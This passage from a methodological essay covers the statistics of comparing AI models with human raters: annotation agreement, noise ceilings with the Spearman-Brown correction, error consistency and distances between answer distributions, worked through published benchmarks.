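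Wang counts only one of the disagreements as a genuine labelling error, but a label is just as wrong if the program misread the answer. Two of the perfect kappas come from 25 items each, and perfect agreement on 25 items is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 11%. Above all, the check compares software with one person who knows the project well, so it provides no evidence that other people would agree with him.

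For the second check, five raters judged 600 items. All five agreed on 85.5% of them, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.851. This is much better evidence that the labels do not depend on one person's views. But kappa for the ten pairs of raters ranged from 0.765 to 0.916. If the pairs with the lowest and highest kappa also had the lowest and highest raw agreement, resampling the items would give intervals of roughly 0.71 to 0.82 and 0.88 to 0.95. These intervals do not overlap, so a study with only two of the raters could have reported a narrow interval that was wrong for the other three. The description of the audit also leaves out who the five raters were, so it is hard to say whom they represent.

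*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants in group conversations, using a language model to judge whether each response meets certain criteria. Eleven Prolific workers provided 869 labels to check the judge. It agreed with people 82.6% of the time (κ = 0.63, interval 0.57 to 0.69), while people agreed with one another 79.3% of the time (κ = 0.56). Xiong and colleagues conclude that the judge is statistically indistinguishable from one more annotator.

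The judge agrees with these workers about as often as they agree with one another. But the human kappa comes from 482 pairs of labels, and even if all were independent, its interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.64. With data this imprecise, failing to find a difference does not show that the judge could replace an annotator. The workers also saw the evidence the judge had cited, which may have biased their answers toward its verdicts.

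### Noise or information

These statistics count disagreement as a defect, and for decades most dataset builders treated it as one too. They collected several labels per item, kept the majority answer and discarded the rest. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the opposition to this practice. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, whereas random error would have averaged out.

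*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes further and argues that the variety of human judgments is worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"), because AI systems should reflect minority values as well as those of the majority. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not settle in advance whether a given disagreement is noise or information. This seems the most sensible position, since the answer can vary by task and researchers can partly test it.

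Giving raters the same items again helps show whether they disagree because of carelessness or different opinions. Careless raters will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict others, while raters with different opinions will repeat their own answers. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rescored some of their images. Their two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. If we read these correlations as shares of variance, about two-thirds of the disagreement between two annotators is noise and one-third is a stable personal difference.

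Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but correlations between annotators ranged from 0.445 to 0.688. These results suggest lasting differences in judgment between annotators, although an average change and a correlation are not directly comparable.

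For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time. The two sets of new ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with the same annotators' earlier ratings. Much of the original disagreement was therefore probably noise. However, the 250 texts included many on which the annotators had first disagreed sharply, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt.

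Few researchers collect data on whether raters agree with themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such data.

If disagreement is mostly noise, a study should report the reliability of the average it uses, along with the number of raters and an uncertainty interval. It should add raters until that reliability is high enough. If the disagreement is informative, keeping only one label per item discards part of the result. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) recommends keeping the whole distribution of labels and reporting results separately for items with high and low agreement. The study should also describe the raters and keep each person's answers linked across items, so that readers can tell a consistent minority from scattered mistakes.

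Resnick and colleagues offer a rule for choosing between the two approaches. If a task has a true answer and every error does equal harm, evaluators should use the true answer where they can get it, as when a biopsy confirms a tumor. If opinions can legitimately differ, or if errors on obvious cases are worse, they should score the AI system against each rater separately and average the scores. A majority vote would treat an answer preferred by 51% of people the same as one preferred by 99%.

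The choice matters most for claims that a model is human-like. Suppose half of all people rate a joke 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. With enough raters, the average of 3 is highly reliable. A model that answers 3 matches that average, even though no person gave the joke a 3.

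## Noise ceilings: the best score a model could reach

Researchers often score a model by correlating its ratings with people's average ratings across a set of items. Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because the average of a few people's ratings is partly noise, which no model can predict. The noise ceiling is the expected score of a perfect model, given the noise in the human data. A correlation of 0.70 is nearly perfect if the ceiling is 0.75, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement if the ceiling is 0.98.

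### Deriving the ceiling

Classical test theory, the traditional account of measurement error in psychology, treats an observed average as a sum of two parts:

**Observed average = true item value + noise**

The true value is the average that an unlimited number of raters from the same population would give. The noise comes from the particular raters in the study and is unrelated to the true value, so the variances of the two parts add. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true values:

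**Reliability = V(true) / V(observed), where V(observed) = V(true) + V(noise)**

A perfect model gives every item its true value. Its correlation with the observed averages is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. Noise adds nothing to the covariance, which therefore equals V(true):

**Ceiling = V(true) / √(V(true) × V(observed)) = √reliability**

Many papers report R squared, the share of variance that a model explains, instead of a correlation. For a simple linear prediction, R squared is the square of the correlation, so its ceiling is the reliability itself.

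If the human averages have a reliability of 0.64, a perfect model correlates with them at 0.80 and explains 64% of their variance. A second panel of the same size would correlate with the first at only 0.64, because its averages also contain noise, unlike the perfect model's predictions.

### Estimating it from ratings

Nobody can observe the true values, so researchers estimate reliability from the agreement between raters. The usual method has four steps:

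1. Split the raters at random into two halves and average each half's ratings of every item.
2. Correlate the two sets of averages across the items.
3. Apply the Spearman-Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), because each half has only half the raters and is noisier than the full panel.
4. Take the square root.

Suppose eight people rate every item, and the average ratings from two halves of the group correlate at 0.60. The corrected reliability is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.87. A model that correlates with the full average at 0.65 has reached 75% of the ceiling. Researchers who used the uncorrected 0.60 as the ceiling would report 108%, and those who used the corrected reliability of 0.75 would report 87%.

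The result depends on the split, so researchers usually average over many splits. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used this method on 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They made 20 splits of the raters into groups of 12 and 13, averaged the correlations, applied the correction and took the square root. Several of the image models they trained to predict the ratings reached about 80% of the noise ceiling.

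The intraclass correlation (ICC) of a panel's average rating is the reliability of that average, so reliability can also be estimated without splitting the panel. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) used the ICC in *SCRIBE*. They asked 921 people to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly a property, such as motion, applied to a word, such as "bus". Some people saw the word alone, and others saw it in a sentence meant to weaken the link (a parked bus) or strengthen it (a bus speeding down a highway). Their system, also called SCRIBE, averages the ratings of four language models on the same questions. The main analysis used eight human ratings per item.

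| Condition | ICC of one rating | ICC of the average of eight | Ceiling | SCRIBE's correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Weakening sentence | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 75% |

When Kolling and colleagues split the eight ratings into halves instead, the ceilings changed by no more than 0.005.

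The version of the ICC has to match the study design. In this study, different people rated different items. A harsh rater therefore lowered only some of the averages, so harshness counted as noise. When the same people rate every item, harshness doesn't affect the correlation, so the consistency version of the ICC gives the right ceiling.

Some researchers instead score a model by its average correlation with individual people. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili and colleagues, 2014), which covers a method for comparing models with brain data, gives lower and upper bounds on the ceiling for this score. The lower bound is the average correlation between each person's data and the mean of everyone else's. That mean is a noisy estimate of the true values, so the result tends to be too low. The upper bound uses the mean of the whole sample, including the person being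 compared. The person's own noise is then on both sides of the comparison, which makes the result too high. The table shows the expected bounds for ratings with an ICC of 0.4.

| People | Lower bound | Perfect model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

With three people, the bounds are so far apart that a model in between could be either mediocre or perfect.

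A model's correlation with the group average can exceed the leave-one-person-out figure, which is therefore not a ceiling. *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, a study of how well vision models predict people's emotional responses to images, reports this figure alongside split-half reliability. The leave-one-person-out figure indicates how well a typical person predicts the group's average, and split-half reliability indicates how stable that average is. The two can differ widely in a large sample. With an ICC of 0.4 and 400 raters per image, a typical person would correlate with the average of the others at 0.63, while two halves of the sample would correlate at 0.99. A model could easily score above 0.63 and still miss much of what people agree on.

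### When the model is noisy too

A model's ratings may also vary, either between runs or between copies trained from different random starting points. Noise on both sides lowers the highest correlation that researchers could observe:

**Highest observable correlation = √(human reliability × model reliability)**

Re Depaolini and Hasson trained each of their image models ten times. They used the average correlation between the predictions of the 45 pairs of copies as the model's reliability, then took the square root of its product with the human figure. Their wording doesn't make clear whether the human figure is the reliability or the ceiling, which is the square root of the reliability. With a human reliability of 0.81 and a model reliability of 0.90, the correct limit is 0.85. Using the human ceiling of 0.90 in the formula by mistake would give 0.90.

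The correction is unnecessary when a model always gives the same answer, as the language models in SCRIBE were set to do. Otherwise, whether to use it depends on the claim. Dividing by the combined limit estimates how well the model would do if researchers could average out its inconsistency. Someone who asks the model only once gets an answer affected by that inconsistency, so a claim about single answers should correct only for the human noise.

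### One name for different quantities

In published papers, "noise ceiling" can mean a reliability, its square root, or the raw correlation between two halves of a sample. The same model can look better or worse depending on which of these its score is divided by.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) estimates the noise ceiling from the reliability of its human data. In the study, 1,290 listeners heard pairs of voice recordings and judged whether both came from the same person. Some recordings were real, some were AI clones and some blended two speakers' voices. Models predicted the share of listeners who answered "same" for each of 9,800 pairs. The corrected split-half reliability was 0.705, which the paper correctly treats as the ceiling for R squared, so the highest possible correlation is 0.84.

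The best of the 11 speech models reached 61% of that ceiling, which is about as close as SCRIBE came to its own. The 61% is a share of the explainable variance, while SCRIBE's 80% for words alone is a share of the highest possible correlation, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Taking the square root of 0.61 puts the best speech model at 78% of the highest possible correlation. Squaring SCRIBE's results gives 64%, 66% and 56% of the explainable variance in the three conditions.

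*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratings of vision-language models with people's emotional responses to images. For LAI-GAI, a set of 480 AI-generated images with 50 to 70 raters each, the paper treats the correlation between the averages of two halves of the raters as a ceiling for any model, although a model could score higher, as the derivation above shows. For ratings of arousal, meaning how stirred up an image makes people feel, the halves correlated at 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, correlated with the human averages at 0.39, which the paper reports as 56% of the ceiling.

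The correct ceiling depends on whether 0.69 already includes the Spearman-Brown correction. The paper doesn't mention the correction, and its treatment of a second set of images suggests that 0.69 is uncorrected. For that set, the researchers had only summary statistics, from which they calculated the reliability of the full sample's average. They then converted the result to the "split-half scale" to make it comparable with the LAI-GAI figures. This conversion makes sense only if the LAI-GAI figures are uncorrected, because a corrected split-half figure already describes the full sample.

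| How to treat the 0.69 | Ceiling for a correlation | Share reached by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| As the limit itself, as in the paper | 0.69 | 56% |
| As a corrected reliability | 0.83 | 47% |
| As an uncorrected correlation between halves | 0.90 | 43% |

The paper therefore overstates the model's share in either case, most likely by 13 percentage points. The error is smaller where people agree strongly. Correcting it lowers the share for sadness only from 98% to 96%, and the average share over all 18 scales from 89% to 85%. The correction also strengthens one of the paper's main conclusions, that models judge arousal poorly even after allowing for human noise.

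Nowicki and colleagues give no ceiling for a third set, the Nencki Affective Picture System, because their copy of the human data contained only averages. But *Characterization of the Nencki Affective Picture System by discrete emotional categories* reports split-half reliabilities with the Spearman-Brown correction, including 0.93 for arousal. The ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.96, and Gemini 3 Flash's score of 0.74 is 77% of it. Comparing the two published arousal reliabilities, 0.69 and 0.93, exaggerates the difference in quality between the two sets of human ratings, because only the second is corrected. With the correction applied to both, they are about 0.82 and 0.93.

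### Why agreement between people is not a limit

Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, while a model's ratings correlate with each person's at 0.55. Researchers might call this superhuman, because the model's ratings predict each person's better than the other person's ratings do.

An ICC of 0.4 means that 40% of the variance in one person's ratings comes from true item values. Two people's ratings share only those true values, so their covariance is V(true). Each person's variance is V(true) + V(noise), so the correlation between two people is V(true) / (V(true) + V(noise)), or 0.40. A perfect predictor of the population's average has no noise, so it correlates with one person at √0.4, or 0.63. The square root of any number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so a perfect predictor correlates more strongly with a person than another person does, unless people agree perfectly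 or not at all.

| Correlation between two people | Perfect model with one person | Perfect model with the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The model with a correlation of 0.55 is therefore at 87% of the ceiling of 0.63. When the ICC is 0.4, a model needs to capture only 40% of the variance in the true values to agree with a person as well as another person would. The average of ten people would correlate with an eleventh at 0.59, compared with 0.40 for a single person, so a model that scores above 0.40 is not necessarily superhuman.

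The same thing happens with labels. Suppose each item has one correct label out of two, and every rater gives it 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters agree on 82% of items, but a perfect model agrees with each of them on 90%. In *MSI-Bench*, the AI judge agreed with the workers slightly more often than they agreed with one another (82.6% against 79.3%). If the workers made independent errors at the same rate, each was right about 88% of the time, and a perfect judge would have agreed with them equally often. The AI judge may have been more accurate than a typical worker while still making mistakes.

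*VIPBench* compares models with both individual listeners and the noise ceiling. The best speech model agreed with the majority of listeners more often than 72% of individual listeners did, but it explained only 61% of the explainable variance. Most individuals predict the majority poorly, so a model can outperform them and still be far from the ceiling.

Kolling and colleagues calculated how many new raters it would take to match SCRIBE's correlation with the average of the original eight. The expected correlation between the average of *m* new raters and the original average is the square root of the product of the two averages' reliabilities. Setting this equal to SCRIBE's correlation and solving for *m* gives 2.6 people for words alone, 5.1 for weakening sentences and 4.1 for strengthening ones. SCRIBE therefore predicts the average better than one participant would, but no better than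 a small panel.

The number of people a model is equivalent to depends on how noisy individual ratings are. SCRIBE was furthest from the ceiling with strengthening sentences, at 75%, compared with 80% for words alone. It was still equivalent to more people with those sentences, because individual ratings were less reliable when people read the word in a sentence, and so more people were needed to match the same quality of prediction.

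### What too few raters do

Having fewer raters lowers the ceiling. With an ICC of 0.4, the ceiling is 0.93 for the average of ten raters, 0.88 for five, 0.82 for three and 0.63 for one. Raw correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are therefore not comparable. When Kolling and colleagues used all their ratings, about 12 per item instead of eight, SCRIBE's correlations rose from 0.73, 0.69 and 0.64 to 0.75, 0.73 and 0.67. Its shares of the ceiling stayed almost the same, at 80%, 80% and 75%.

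In *VIPBench*, pairs of different real recordings had about 40 judgments each and a reliability of 0.85 to 0.87. Pairs with a voice clone had only about ten judgments each and a reliability of 0.52 to 0.58. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 40 judgments per pair would have raised the reliability for clones to between 0.81 and 0.85, so the gap does not show that listeners found clones much harder to judge consistently.

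Reliability can also be low because the items vary little. When both recordings were segments of the same original, nearly all listeners thought they heard the same speaker in both, and reliability was 0.59 despite about 37 judgments per pair.

A low ceiling does no harm if researchers know it precisely, because they can correct for the noise by dividing the model's score by it. But with few raters and items, the estimate of the ceiling is unstable. Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.80 with the true values, so its real share of the ceiling is 80%. The table shows roughly what studies with 50 items would find if the ICC is 0.4, ignoring error in the model's own correlation.

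| Raters per item | Actual ceiling | Typical range of estimated ceilings | Share of ceiling a study would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 69% to 121% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.89 | 73% to 95% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 78% to 83% |

With two raters, the same model could appear well below the ceiling or far above it. If the two raters disagree more than usual, the estimated ceiling is too low, which makes the model's score relative to it too high. If the correlation between the raters is negative, the ceiling can't be calculated, because a negative reliability has no real square root.

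A share above 100% therefore indicates error in the estimates or the wrong formula, not superhuman performance. Kolling and colleagues found such values when they compared two rounds of human ratings. The average ratings from the two rounds correlated at 0.81, 0.71 and 0.66 in the three conditions. After correction for the noise in both rounds, the correlations rose to 1.02, 1.03 and 1.02, which they attribute to estimation noise. If the two rounds measured exactly the same thing, the true correlation would be 1, and estimates would fall above it about as often as below.

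Researchers should report the share of the ceiling that a model reaches with its own confidence interval. If they resample people and items to calculate the interval, they should recalculate both the ceiling and the model's correlation in every draw. The total number of raters can also make the ceiling look more precise than it is. In *VIPBench*, the ten most active of the 1,290 listeners gave 30% of all judgments, so the ceiling depends disproportionately on those ten people.

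The Spearman-Brown formula also gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability:

**Raters needed = target × (1 − ICC) / (ICC × (1 − target))**

The ICC here is for a single rating. To reach a reliability of 0.90, which puts the ceiling at 0.95, Kolling and colleagues calculate that they would need about 14 raters per item for words alone, 25 for weakening sentences and 29 for strengthening ones. With 323 word-property pairs in each condition, the total is about 22,000 ratings, compared with the 11,983 they collected. At 13 ratings per person, the study would have needed about 1,700 participants instead of 921.

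The number of raters needed also depends heavily on the task. When the same kind of participants rated the same words on the same scale, adding a sentence roughly doubled that number. A panel size that worked in an earlier study may therefore be far too small for a new set of items.

### What a model at the ceiling may still get wrong

A correlation ignores differences in level, so a model can reach the ceiling even if its ratings are consistently too high or too low. SCRIBE's ratings were about one point lower than people's for words alone. Its mean squared error there was 2.59, whereas a perfect model would have had an error of 0.36 because of noise in the human averages. Consistently low ratings accounted for 42% of SCRIBE's error. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Gemini 3 Flash reached about 97% of the corrected ceiling on how much an image makes people want to avoid it, but its ratings were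 off by an average of 0.76 points on a seven-point scale.

A high score also does not show that the model uses the same information as people. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that two of their image models predicted authenticity ratings mainly by tracking image quality, which correlates with authenticity. The other successful models generally differed in which parts of an image mattered to their predictions, even when those predictions were about equally good.

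The ceiling applies only to people like the raters, working under the same conditions. Kolling and colleagues compared their ratings for words alone with averages published by other researchers in 2016 for the same words and properties. Those older human averages reached only 84% of the ceiling. Noise in the older ratings probably explains part of the shortfall, and differences between the two groups of people or their instructions may explain the rest. SCRIBE's 80% is closer to the older human averages than to the ceiling.

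Most importantly for claims that a model is human-like, the calculation treats every difference between raters as noise. Tang and Groh describe the variance that no model can explain as chance variation between listeners. But listeners could name the first speaker in about 22% of judgments, and research the paper cites found that people match familiar voices more accurately. Some of that variance may therefore reflect a stable difference between people who know a voice and people who do not.

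A good score can hide large differences in taste, as in this invented example. Two equally large groups of people rate a set of jokes. Of the variance in each person's ratings, 20% comes from tastes that everyone shares, 60% from tastes on which the two groups are exactly opposed, and 20% from random error. In the average of 100 randomly chosen people, the opposed tastes nearly cancel out. The average has a reliability of 0.96 and a ceiling of 0.98.

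A model that captures only the shared tastes reaches that ceiling, but its correlation with any one person is only 0.45. Two people chosen at random correlate at 0.20 on average, so the model seems to predict a person's ratings better than another person's ratings do. But two people from the same group correlate at 0.80, and a model of that group's tastes would correlate with each member at 0.89. Despite its nearly perfect score, the first model misses three-quarters of what is consistent in each person's sense of humor. Researchers would have to compare agreement within groups with agreement between groups to discover this, which requires several raters from each group who have rated the same jokes.

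## Comparing error patterns and distributions of answers

Correlations with average ratings suit tasks where people answer on a scale. On a test with right and wrong answers, researchers have to compare a model with people item by item, because two test takers with the same accuracy may fail on different items. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) asked 45 AI models to name the object in 80 black silhouettes and compared the results with published answers from ten people. An image classifier called ViT-B/16 and the far more general GPT-5.5 both got about 76% right. GPT-5.5 tended to fail on the silhouettes that people found hard, but ViT-B/16 failed on those much less often.

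### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a measure of this overlap. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

**Error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Two decision makers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, they agree on a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) of the items by chance.

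Suppose a person and a model classify the same 400 images and each gets 300 right.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Person wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Suppose two observers each miss 100 of 400 images, and 50 of the images they miss are the same, twice as many as chance would produce. They agree on 300 images, or 75%. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, so error consistency is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33. With the same accuracies, error consistency would have been 1 if they had missed the same 100 images and −0.33 if they had shared no errors.

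The measure ignores which wrong answer each of them gave. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) gives the example of two systems that both misclassify pictures of bears, one as cats and the other as books. It proposes also comparing the wrong answers themselves. This comparison has less data, since only 50 of the 400 images in the table above have two wrong answers.

### When one side is more accurate

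Error consistency can reach 1 only if the person and the model have the same accuracy. If a person gets 75% right and a model 95%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 20% of the items, whatever the reasons for their errors. The table shows the highest possible error consistency with a person who gets 75% right.

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.00 |
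| 85% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 |

This limit affects one of the best-known results in the 2020 study. Geirhos and colleagues tested ten people and a set of neural networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average error consistency between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was 0.068, which the paper describes as little above chance.

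But people named the shape correctly 62% to 86% of the time, while ResNet-50 did so only 18% of the time. With accuracies that far apart, its average error consistency with the ten people could not have exceeded about 0.12. The network's low accuracy is already clear evidence that it classified these images differently from people, and the error consistency of 0.068 adds little.

Models are now often more accurate than people. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models match or exceed human accuracy even on heavily distorted images. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025), a model with 96% accuracy had an error consistency of 0.01 with one group of people and 0.08 with another. The paper concludes that the model does not capture human errors. That may be right, but if people were correct 75% of the time, for example, no model with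 96% accuracy could have had an error consistency above about 0.21.

### Error consistency as a rate of copying

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain the measure using a hypothetical model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of items and answers the rest independently. If the model and the person are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied. The 0.33 in the example is therefore what we would expect if the model copied one result in three. This interpretation makes the scale easier to understand and lets researchers simulate data before they run a study.

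If the person's accuracy is a and the model's is b, the relationship becomes:

**Error consistency = share copied × 2a(1 − a) / (a + b − 2ab)**

Suppose people get 75% of items right and two models each copy people's results on 20% of items. If one model scores 55% overall and the other 95%, their error consistencies with people are 0.16 and 0.27. The second model looks more human-like, although both copy at the same rate.

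The distortion disappears when people get exactly half the items right, because the fraction then equals 1 whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend making the task hard enough that people are wrong as often as right. In their practical advice, however, they suggest an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%. This follows the usual practice in perception research, which keeps participants motivated while leaving room for errors. Some distortion remains at 75%, so a paper should report the accuracy of both the people and the model alongside the error consistency.

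### How many trials it takes

Most earlier papers reported error consistency without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues calculate one by bootstrapping the items, keeping the two results for each item together, and taking the middle 95% of the recalculated values.

The table gives the approximate width of that interval, calculated with the standard large-sample formula for kappa. The calculation assumes a true error consistency of 0.5 and equal accuracy on both sides.

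| Trials | Both 75% accurate | Both 90% accurate | Both 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The interval is wider at high accuracy because there are few errors to compare. When trials are few and accuracy is close to 100%, the estimate also tends to be too low. In some samples one side makes no errors, and error consistency is then zero even if the true value is high.

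Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each person and model. That is enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.5, but similar models often differ by much less, and the number of trials needed to detect those differences soon becomes impractical with human participants.

### Model-vs-Human and Brain-Score reanalyzed

Klein and colleagues applied their method to Model-vs-Human, a widely used benchmark that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues introduced in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The human data consist of 85,120 answers from 90 people to 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and people then chose one of 16 categories. The best of the 52 models in the 2021 paper were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but people's errors resembled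 one another's more than they resembled any model's.

Although 90 people took part in total, each experiment typically had only four to six. Geirhos and colleagues defend this design, which is standard in perception research. A few people who each complete many trials in a darkened laboratory, with a calibrated screen and tested eyesight, give cleaner data than a large online crowd. Cleaner data is a good reason to trust each person's results, but it does not show that five other people would make the same errors.

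The gap between human-human and human-model consistency was roughly 0.2, about the width of the interval for a single comparison with 400 trials. The benchmark's final scores are more precise because they average over people, conditions and image sets. Klein and colleagues resampled the data behind the whole calculation and confirmed the main conclusion that people are more consistent with one another than with the models. But differences in accuracy likely explain part of the gap, since two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a model do.

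The ranking of the models was less secure. Every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbors. Overlap is a cautious test, because all the models were tested on the same images and a direct comparison of two models would be more precise. But the order also changed when Klein and colleagues resampled the data. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the resampled ones averaged 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 6% of the pairs swapped, or roughly 80 of 1,326.

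Brain-Score, which ranks neural networks by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human data for part of its score. Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated those answers with the copying model, using a plausible accuracy for each network. Among the top 30 networks, one trained on images with captions came first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

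Klein and colleagues describe a bootstrap that resamples trials but not people, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty from having so few observers.

### How much depends on the observers

The silhouette study by Athreya and Malladi shows how much the choice of observers can matter. Human-human error consistency averaged 0.489 over all 45 pairs of the study's ten observers. Only four of the 34 models that were more accurate than people reached that level: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.589, and its interval included 0.489.

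Agreement between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. All 45 models would have exceeded the human level if the study had used only the two people who agreed least, and none would have come close to it if the study had used only the two who agreed most. The models' scores would also have changed, since they depend on the same people. Ten observers give a much steadier average than two, but this study's confidence intervals also resample only the images.

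Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Physion*, used a much larger human baseline. They recruited 100 people for each of eight kinds of simulated scene, such as falling dominoes or cloth draped over an object. Participants watched the first second and a half of 150 videos and predicted whether two objects would touch. After excluding 112 of the 800 people for inattentive or inconsistent answers, the researchers had about 86 per kind of scene. This let them compare each model's agreement with people to a well-measured range of agreement between people. They calculated kappa on the predictions themselves instead of on whether the predictions were correct.

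Some models received the exact positions of all the objects, which people had to judge by eye. These models matched human accuracy on many scenes, but no model fully reached the human range of agreement. The difference was clearest on videos that fooled most people, such as those in which a teetering object fell the less likely way. On those videos, the predictions of the models with exact positions did not correlate with people's. An error that nearly everyone makes is strong evidence about how people judge a scene, but researchers need many participants to distinguish it from a few individual slips.

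### Tasks without one right answer

Error consistency requires an answer key. For questions about humor, morality or social situations, the key may be only the opinion of whoever wrote the benchmark. To find out how well such keys reflect people's answers, Ying and colleagues took 30 random items from each of nine benchmarks and collected 2,685 answers from 117 people on Prolific. Participants set a slider between 0 and 100 for each answer option and then rated their confidence.

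The researchers converted these answers back into choices so they could compare them with the official labels. On yes-or-no questions, a rating above 50 counted as "yes". Where each option had its own slider, the highest-rated option counted as the answer. People's answers agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time, on average over the nine benchmarks. Dividing the number of answers by the 30 items gives the average number of ratings per item.

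| Benchmark | Ratings per item | Agreement with the official label |
|---|---|---|
| Dark humor detection | 22 | 73% |
| Social support | 11 | 45% |
| Moral permissibility | 11 | 72% |
| Simple ethical questions | 10 | 88% |
| BigToM (reasoning about beliefs) | 9.5 | 82% |
| Irony identification | 9 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 7 | 73% |
| Social IQA (everyday situations) | 6 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |

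People's 45% agreement with the labels for social support was poor but probably better than chance. The paper calls it below chance because it puts chance at 50%, but the task has three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

For some items, about ten ratings are enough to cast doubt on the official label. One item asked how supportive the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is. The official label was "unsupportive", but the average of 11 ratings was 69.4, with a standard deviation of 21.6. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 55 to 84, well above the bottom third of the scale, which counted as unsupportive.

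Average agreement of about 70% with a set of labels could arise in at least two ways. Everyone might accept the same 70% of the labels and reject the rest, which would suggest that the rest are wrong. Or people might split 70 to 30 on every item, and then no single label could represent them. Telling these cases apart requires a good estimate of the split on each item, which four ratings per item cannot provide. Even when a population is evenly divided between two answers, four randomly chosen people will all agree one time in eight.

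### Distances between distributions

Comparing a model's spread of answers with people's, as Ying and colleagues recommend, requires a measure of distance. Let p be the share of people who give a particular answer, and q the model's probability of giving it. Two common measures of the difference add up a term for each possible answer:

**Total variation distance = ½ × sum of |p − q|**

**Kullback-Leibler divergence = sum of p × log(p / q)**

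Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and a model gives one 80% of the time and the other 20%. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3, which means 30% of the model's answers would have to change for its distribution to match people's.

Kullback-Leibler divergence for the same example is 0.22 with natural logarithms. It heavily penalizes a model for giving a very low probability to an answer that many people choose, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose. Its value also changes if p and q are swapped, so a paper has to state which distribution comes first. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) therefore prefers the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each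 distribution with the average of the two and is always finite and symmetric.

### Why a perfect model looks wrong

Researchers have to estimate the true human shares from the answers of a few people, and the noise in those answers raises the measured distance. Suppose people are evenly divided between two answers and a perfect model gives each answer a probability of 50%. Five people can split 5-0, 4-1 or 3-2, so the model's distance from them is 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1. The average is 0.19, weighted by how often each split occurs.

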